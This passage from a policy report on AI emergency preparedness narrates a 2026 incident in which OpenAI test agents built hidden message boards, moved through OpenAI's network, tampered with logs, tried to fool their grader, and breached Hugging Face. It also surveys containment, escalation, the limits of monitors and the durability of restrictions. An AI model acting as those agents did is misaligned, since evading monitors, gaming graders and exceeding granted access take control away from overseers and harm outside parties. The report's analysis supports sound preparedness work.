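The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested all six stages. The damage was small, so the attack was only a deviation on the Playbook's scale, but the companies involved have published a detailed record of their response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal test, after weeks of warning signs.

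| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Probed Hugging Face's servers from two hijacked accounts | OpenAI missed it |
| Late May | Used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what was happening |
| 27 June | Used the board to move through OpenAI's network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
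| 4–6 July | Crashed an internal service | OpenAI cleared the board, fixed a flaw and resumed work |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the board | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the attack |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed it, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
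| 20 July | | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern among them revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

The attack also faded partly on its own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that activity had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and the agents had found little that helped them. Nobody knows how much further they would have gone with more time.

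OpenAI took four days to connect the public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later it received an alert about the agents' activity inside its own network. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. By then nine days had passed since the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

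### What later reports changed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report suggests that this gave the team too much credit, because later events with no apparent connection to Hugging Face triggered the alert.

The August reports also revealed the missed warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June and the sighting a month earlier. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

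The attack was also larger than people had thought. About 700 agents took part, not one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Responders need to understand such motives to guess what the agents will target next.

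Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems, so information about the response comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company also hadn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

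More came out in September. An independent researcher in Germany found evidence of the probing on 13 May, which seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had disclosed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carries a Reuters report that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In one, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after an AI safety group found the activity.

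### Recognising an emergency

Developers are usually best placed to detect a dangerous system, since they can see its records. But Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments track computing resources.

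The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers one set of criteria, drawn up with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. It also defines five warning levels above Level 0, which is normal operation.

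| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread; three or more behaviours appear in one case; systems strategically conceal what they do; measurable harm occurs |
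| 5 | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, tampered with records of their actions and harmed an outside company, which suggests Level 4. The scale needs a rule for tests that affect systems or people outside the test.

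An emergency plan also needs instructions for each level, which the institute has left to later publications. The plan would have to start before Level 5, because corrections have already failed by then.

### Finding out whose system it is

After detecting the attack, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, a task that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, but companies need that access before an attack.

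Even with a good reconstruction, Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it. RAND has studied what government leaders might do under the same uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a "Day After AGI" exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

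In the first half of the exercise, attacks on self-driving cars, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If China had attacked, they favoured an assertive response to prevent it from acting elsewhere, for example near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so a mistake about the culprit could turn an AI accident into a confrontation between nuclear powers. The players identified a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening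 the defences of critical infrastructure.

The players also found that they had no plan. They didn't know which systems to shut down first, or whether the government could shut down only the dangerous ones. In one run, they realised that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to coordinate a response. All four groups wanted a channel to China set up in advance, and the AI incident hotline that Amodei welcomed in November may provide one.

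These findings list what the players thought they lacked. Each run lasted two hours, the players needed no preparation, and the scenario changed slightly between runs. In three of the four groups, most players were analysts. RAND hasn't yet shown that better attribution or a written plan would have improved the outcome, although it intends to give players such tools in later runs.

### When to raise the alarm

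Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that there were "no clear thresholds" for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety policies handled escalation differently. They recommended that developers write clear procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

During the alert of 27 June, on-call staff had evidence that agents were moving through the network. With no threshold to follow, they had to judge for themselves whether this justified stopping a test that colleagues wanted to finish, and they let it run.

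OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In June, by contrast, someone had to make the case for stopping. Half an hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines.

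Governments mostly rely on reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares them. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A deadline helps only if the company knows it has something to report, and OpenAI went nine days without knowing. Officials who receive a report must still decide whether they are facing an emergency.

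### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Containment stops a system from acting or spreading, without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher names five things an AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Responders contain it by cutting off one or more of these.

Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidents and for hostile systems. In an accident, no system is trying to escape human control. For example, trading programs might react to one another so fast that prices collapse before anyone can intervene. Automatic circuit-breakers suit such cases because the danger ends once the systems stop interacting. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. People set up circuit-breakers in advance and can reset them quickly. If a circuit-breaker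 fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

In an adversarial incident, the system adapts to whatever the responders do. The responders therefore need to escalate in steps, and each harsher measure needs approval from more senior people. They keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher combines the two methods with three classes of severity:

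| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against a hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| **0:** measures affect one facility at most | Automatic cutoffs, isolated environments, human approval for key steps | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| **1:** serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, limits on computing | Shutting down networks and data centres, with help from other countries |
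| **2:** widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries, cutting links across borders | Switching off power and production to prevent something even worse |

The response may have to jump from one class to the next. Gruetzemacher thinks a system that has spread beyond one data centre will probably have spread to far more than two or three.

False alarms make circuit-breakers extremely dangerous at the top of the table but do little harm at the bottom. Suppose monitors check 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. If each of the ten false alarms pauses a single run for half an hour, the company loses five hours of computing a day. If each cut off a region's electricity, the region would have ten blackouts a day. For this reason, Gruetzemacher generally reserves Class 2 for human decisions made at the highest political level with very strong evidence.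 An exception might be an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold, for a crisis in which people could no longer act.

The division between accidental and adversarial incidents is useful for planning but can be hard to apply in an emergency. The July agents fit both descriptions. They began to coordinate without anyone intending it, which Gruetzemacher counts as accidental, but they also got round OpenAI's countermeasures, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. Responders who aren't sure would be safer assuming that a system will adapt, at least until they have checked.

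### Last resorts

If a hostile AI system had spread around the world, governments would have only a few bad options. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercises, examined three global options in 2025: shutting down the internet, using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and fighting the system with specialised AI. A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. The table draws on Gruetzemacher's discussion of Vermeer's work and divides the third option into two.

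| Option | Can it work? | What harm would it do? |
|---|---|---|
| **Shut down the internet** | A complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, and a partial one would probably let the system keep spreading | Supply chains could collapse |
| **Electromagnetic pulse** | One explosion covers only a region, so a global response would take many | Billions of people could lose medical care, food and water |
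| **Hunter-killer AI** that finds and deletes the rogue system | Nobody has built one, and it would probably need as much freedom as the system it hunts | It could get out of control too |
| **"Digital vermin"**: simple programs that use up the computing resources the rogue system needs | Vermeer is unsure that they could compete with it | They could also use up computing resources that people need |

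The two AI options would do less immediate harm, but they can't quickly cut off a system's power or connections. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks they would be more useful for removing a system that other measures had already contained.

The first two would almost certainly cause harm, while officials might still doubt that a rogue AI was behind the crisis. Other countries might also mistake the explosions that create a pulse for a nuclear attack. A government would need extraordinary confidence in its evidence before choosing either option, and the RAND players' trouble identifying the attacker suggests it might not have that confidence in time.

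### Removing the threat

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early brings back the original emergency. If a government disconnects a group of data centres to stop a hostile system, the system can no longer act, but its parameters are still on the disks. If engineers reconnect the data centres without finding and deleting those parameters, the system could start again, perhaps having learned from its first attempt.

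OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in early July. It cleared the agents' message board, fixed the flaw they had been exploiting and believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But it hadn't changed the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate. When testing resumed, they built a new board by a different method within two days.

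OpenAI was more thorough after 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models and locked away the parameters. Six days later, they found another version from the same family and shut it down too. OpenAI had missed this version even though it owned the servers, had all the records and faced no model that was hiding copies of itself.

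A hostile system could make the search much harder by leaving dormant copies on ordinary people's devices or persuading someone to protect it. The only sure way Gruetzemacher knows to remove such a threat is to keep containment in place permanently or replace the infrastructure. Governments would be unlikely to do either unless the disaster had already been close to existential, because people would badly want their networks back.

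### Recovery

After July, Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had entered, and OpenAI approved its research tasks for restart one by one, under tighter restrictions. Neither company had to restore services that people depend on to stay alive.

Recovery from a Class 1 or Class 2 incident would be much slower, because the response would have stopped essential services. For this reason, the RAND players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher also recommends restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode", so engineers can run checks before restoring full service. Deciding when those checks are good enough may be the hardest part. A government could restore electricity quickly and still fail to recover if its institutions no longer functioned, or if people had permanently lost important choices about their future.

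### China's emergency planning

China has included AI in its national emergency plans, which the RAND players thought the United States had not done. In a February 2025 plan, the government listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas needing monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

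Chinese officials manage natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics in the same four phases. They try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, respond when one happens, and rebuild afterwards. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and give companies a common four-level scale for rating their severity.

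China's arrangements are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues note that the country's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Another official document names loss of control as a risk but isn't binding. The researchers want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. For emergency response, they suggest that developers cut off access to a dangerous model and that computing companies watch for signs of a system copying itself.

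Chinese regulators have already acted quickly in a minor case. In early 2026, they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete their emails or important business data. This shows that the authorities can restrict a product across their own institutions, but not that they can control an AI that resists. China's system would help most with deciding who is in charge, and much less with finding and removing a hostile AI.

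### Whether a plan can come too late

The main objection to emergency planning is that a dangerous system might act too fast, or hide too well, for anyone to respond. Somani and colleagues accept that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher agrees that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

A simple model shows why delay matters so much. If a system doubles its number of copies every $d$ hours and responders take $t$ hours to contain it, the number of copies they face is

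$$N = 2^{t/d}$$

If the number of copies of a system doubles every 12 hours, there is still about one copy after 30 minutes, but there are 256 after four days and about 262,000 after nine. Responding after four days instead of nine therefore leaves about a thousandth as many copies to find. A system that hides gains the same advantage as one that copies itself quickly, because the delay is measured from when it first copies itself, not from when someone notices.

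One reply is that people can still contain most of the severe scenarios that researchers describe, including eight of the 12 whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated. This is a good reason to have a plan, but weak evidence about how often a plan would work, since the 12 exclude every scenario whose cost they couldn't estimate. A containable scenario can also still do great harm, since one of the eight is the release of a lethal virus.

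The Institute for Security and Technology also says that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would give responders more time, but only if they noticed. Responders had plenty of time in July, because an OpenAI team had seen the agents misbehaving about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The response failed because people didn't act on what they knew, and a better plan could have fixed that.

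OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors also read the agents' written reasoning, where many of the agents discussed the attack openly. A system that kept its plans out of that reasoning would be much harder to catch.

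To prepare for a system that stays hidden until nobody can stop it, Gruetzemacher suggests physical controls for shutting down power plants quickly, and built-in hardware that prevents robots and other autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation. These measures could let people regain control when they otherwise couldn't, although doing so might still involve extremely heavy losses.

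## Whether restrictions can last

A perennial restriction that starts in 2026 has to still work in 2050, when the people who wrote it have retired and the technology has changed many times. Society can survive some risk every year only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough to keep their total small. If restrictions slowly weaken, the yearly risk grows instead.

For restrictions to last for decades, people would have to remain able to reach the systems they want to restrict. Building or running an unrestricted system would have to remain too hard or too expensive for most of those who might want one. Companies and governments would have to keep choosing restraint even when they would benefit from dropping it. Users would also have to manage without any system that had to be switched off.

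### How quickly open models catch up

Open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by counting back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first public closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

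The delay is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on a cybersecurity index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models in October and scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores on the index come from only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes separate tests that showed a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

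| Open-weight model | Ability | Closed model it roughly matches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Amazon Ergo | General | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days at release, 177 by 3 December |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

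If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 to itself, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored as well, 64 days later. The 93-day figure is higher because Raschka measured it 29 days after Kimi became available, when no open-weight model had yet passed Kimi's score.

More generally, if a company withholds a model for a time $W$, and a comparable open-weight model appears after a delay $L$, the company keeps those abilities from the public for

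$$\min(W, L)$$

OpenAI's 27-day delay of Astra was shorter than any delay in the table, so every day of it probably had an effect. But a company that withheld a model for 50 years would gain only about three months on Raschka's figure, or 0.5% of that period, and six to seven months on Epoch's figure for hacking, or about 1%.

The true gain could be larger. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models. Some developers also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which they can't do if nobody outside the company can query the stronger model. But a rival may release an equally capable closed model before any open-weight developer does. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Still, a closed model at least comes with safeguards that its developer can update.

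A restriction that lasts only a few months can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers were testing a competitor's model, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested earlier open-weight models.

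Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. So a five-month head start is most useful to organisations that install fixes quickly.

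### Why nobody can recall a published model

The June suspension took effect within hours because Anthropic could cut off access to its models. If the Chinese government ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could close its service and delete the files from its website, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies. They could run the model on private machines that nobody monitors, pass it on, and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If researchers later discovered a dangerous fault in the model, they could warn its users but couldn't make them stop using it.

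Open-weight releases therefore set a minimum level of capability that everyone can obtain, and that minimum only rises. If every country banned new releases tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available in 2050. A ban in one country would have much less effect. Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model, but Kimi had already scored higher than Ergo when Amazon released it, so blocking the release would not have lowered the minimum.

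Anyone can now download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which the US government tried to keep from foreign nationals in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models perform about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The result covers only hacking, so it is little evidence of whether either model could escape human control.

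The gap between closed and open-weight models has been fairly steady. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, an open-weight model first matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A steady gap gives people time to prepare for each new ability, but it doesn't keep any ability out of circulation for good, because every ability that closed models gain becomes public a few months later.

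Safeguards around a system can outlast its developer's control, though. A power company that downloads an open-weight model for its maintenance agent can still keep the agent away from the control room. Its old test results also remain valid, since the developer can't change or withdraw the model. But each operator of an open-weight model has to impose its own restrictions, and some won't, whereas the developer of a closed model can impose a restriction on every user.

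### Running a model and training one

Even a model that anyone can download needs computing power to run, but the cost of running models is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The longer report behind that article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same trend as a 47% fall per quarter since 2023.

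Training a new model of a given ability also gets cheaper, but more slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an estimate that the necessary computation falls threefold a year. Roodman and Bye say that AI's price is falling six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing also gets about 35% cheaper each year. If both estimates are right, the cost of training falls roughly 4.6-fold a year.

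| Years from now | Running a task that costs $100 today | Training a model that costs $100 million today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.70 | $22 million |
| 2 | $0.59 | $4.7 million |
| 5 | 0.03 cents | $49,000 |

Either trend could slow, so the last row is not a forecast. The training column also leaves out what a newcomer would have to pay for salaries, data and failed experiments. And the averages hide a lot of variation. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's models fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

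The five benchmarks don't include hacking, but AISI's prices for hacking tasks also suggest that costs are falling quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model from four months earlier cost $15.17, or 2.5 times as much. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the older model would cost 2.4 times as much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than a closed model from five months earlier, compared with about three times cheaper under the same trend. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants to make.

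The two trends weaken different rules. Better methods weaken limits on training, which have to keep falling to have the same effect. If methods keep improving threefold a year, after 20 years the treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations would have to drop to about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which a single leading chip from 2025 can perform in under a second. The trend will surely slow before then, but nobody knows when, and a perennial limit has to remain enforceable however long that takes.

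A limit on training would also leave existing models unrestricted. To restrict those, governments would have to limit how people run them, and the 13-fold trend matters more for that kind of limit. If cheaper computing explains about a 1.5-fold fall each year, better software and smaller models explain most of the rest, so the same 16 chips could do perhaps eight times as much work each year. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A rule that covers only data centres would miss models run on ordinary computers.

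Cheaper AI also helps the people who maintain safeguards. A company that can't afford to have a second model check every action of its agents today might be able to next year. Whether this benefit lasts depends on how much of the savings people spend on running more agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If monitoring each agent gets 13 times cheaper but companies run 13 times as many agents, monitoring costs the same in total, and staff have 13 times as many alerts to deal with.

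### The pressure to release

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. It still planned to publish the model's parameters within days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that giving the model away could make commercial sense because other companies can then run it on their own chips, and it spreads much further than Moonshot could take it alone.

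That logic may put export controls at odds with restrictions on open-weight models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers has an extra reason to let others run its models for them. Export controls might therefore slow the training of Chinese models while encouraging companies to publish the weights.

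Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, so the pressure doesn't come only from China. Closed developers also respond to competitors, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them take fewer precautions if others are careless. But the leading closed companies would gain from a rule against publishing powerful models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". He may be right about the danger, but his employer would also sell more subscriptions if free alternatives disappeared. Companies can have a commercial reason to support a restriction for a long time when it falls mainly on their competitors.

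### How reliance raises the price of a stop

Restrictions on models in use face a different problem, because stopping a model becomes more disruptive as reliance on it grows. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and the June suspension showed that companies already depended on a model that was three days old.

In the earlier example, a suspension costing $950 million was worthwhile if the $100 billion disaster it would prevent was at least about 1% likely. If users' reliance doubled every year for five years, the same suspension would cost about $30 billion, and officials could justify it only if they thought the disaster was at least 30% likely.

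A disaster might also get worse as reliance grows, since a system with more users and more access can do more damage. If both doubled each year, the threshold would stay at 1%. But everyone would feel the losses from a stop immediately, while whether a disaster was coming would remain a matter of opinion, so officials would probably hesitate more even at the same threshold. Officials can slow the growth of reliance by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a tested way of working without any one model. This costs little now but would be expensive to introduce after the staff who know the old methods have left.

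The June suspension may also have backfired by making open-weight models more attractive to users. A company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to choose an open-weight model next time, because nobody can take it away.

### Chips and rival governments

AI's dependence on advanced chips is the best reason to think that some restrictions could last. Barnett and Scher observe that training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can find a large data centre, and they can ask those companies where their chips went.

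Growth in AI computing power makes restrictions easier to sustain in one way, by shrinking the share of chips that are untracked. Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly additions to this computing power are growing about 2.5-fold each year. If governments began tracking every new chip today and that growth continued, the older, untracked chips would make up only 16% of the world's total after two years. They would still work, however, and if training efficiency tripled each year, they could by then train models that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start.

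Smuggling is already a problem. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia despite export controls. At the 2025 price for leading chips given in MIRI's treaty proposal, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, enough for 6,000 of the largest clusters the treaty would leave unmonitored. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply, which gives it a strong motive to build its own chip industry. Once it does, there will be more factories to monitor, and some will be in China, where the United States can't inspect them without permission.

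Barnett and Scher warn that training might one day need far fewer chips. MIRI's treaty designers add that the longer governments wait, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to loosen. Chip controls could plausibly work for about ten years, but restrictions lasting 50 years would probably need something to replace them.

Rival governments share an interest in avoiding loss of control, because none of them could control the resulting system. Chinese and American officials don't have to trust each other to want their own power grids to stay under human command, and each government can restrict systems at home without a treaty. The shared interest offers less protection if a government believes it can control a dangerous system and use it to gain an advantage over its rival. One mistake could then be enough to lose control.

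Governments might instead keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage any rival that moves too fast, a scenario Barnett and Scher describe. Barnett and Scher doubt it would be stable, because each side must be able to see what the other is building and damage it, and they rate the risk of war as high. They prefer that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt development, and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. Countries that doubt the need for a halt could still agree to build the switch, but they would have to keep it working for decades, even if they never used it.

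### Restraints that have lasted

The nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 test explosions between 1945 and 1996. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all such explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force because some required countries have not ratified it.

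The main nuclear powers have held back from testing for about 30 years, although the treaty banning tests has never taken effect. Detection helped. More than 300 stations worldwide listen for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles, and they picked up all six North Korean tests. The main powers also no longer needed to test, because they could maintain their weapons using computer simulations and data from earlier explosions. Even so, American officials have accused Russia and China of very small tests that the stations might miss, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

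Restrictions on AI development would be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre, and an improvement to an algorithm gives off no signal. Nuclear powers could also stop testing and keep their weapons, whereas an AI company that stops training gives up the next product it hopes to sell.

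The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody checks. It came into force in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. If a state could hide a programme of that size for nearly two decades, it could probably hide a small team of AI researchers for as long.

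Smallpox is a closer parallel to suspending an AI system, because the virus still exists. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries have since agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Member states have repeatedly put off destroying it, partly so that scientists can use it to develop vaccines and treatments. Neither laboratory is known to have let it escape in more than 40 years. International inspectors visit both laboratories, the stocks fit in a few freezers, and hardly anyone could profit from removing them.

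The arrangement has still had failures. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s, and some of the virus in them could still grow. Officials had lost track of these vials in a government building for about 60 years, so they would have little hope of finding every copy of a file.

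Guarding the freezers that hold smallpox also protects people less than it once did. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2017 a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Someone who wanted smallpox might no longer need to steal it, although rebuilding it would still take rare skills and a laboratory. A published AI model doesn't need to be rebuilt, because anyone with the file has the whole system and can copy it for almost nothing.
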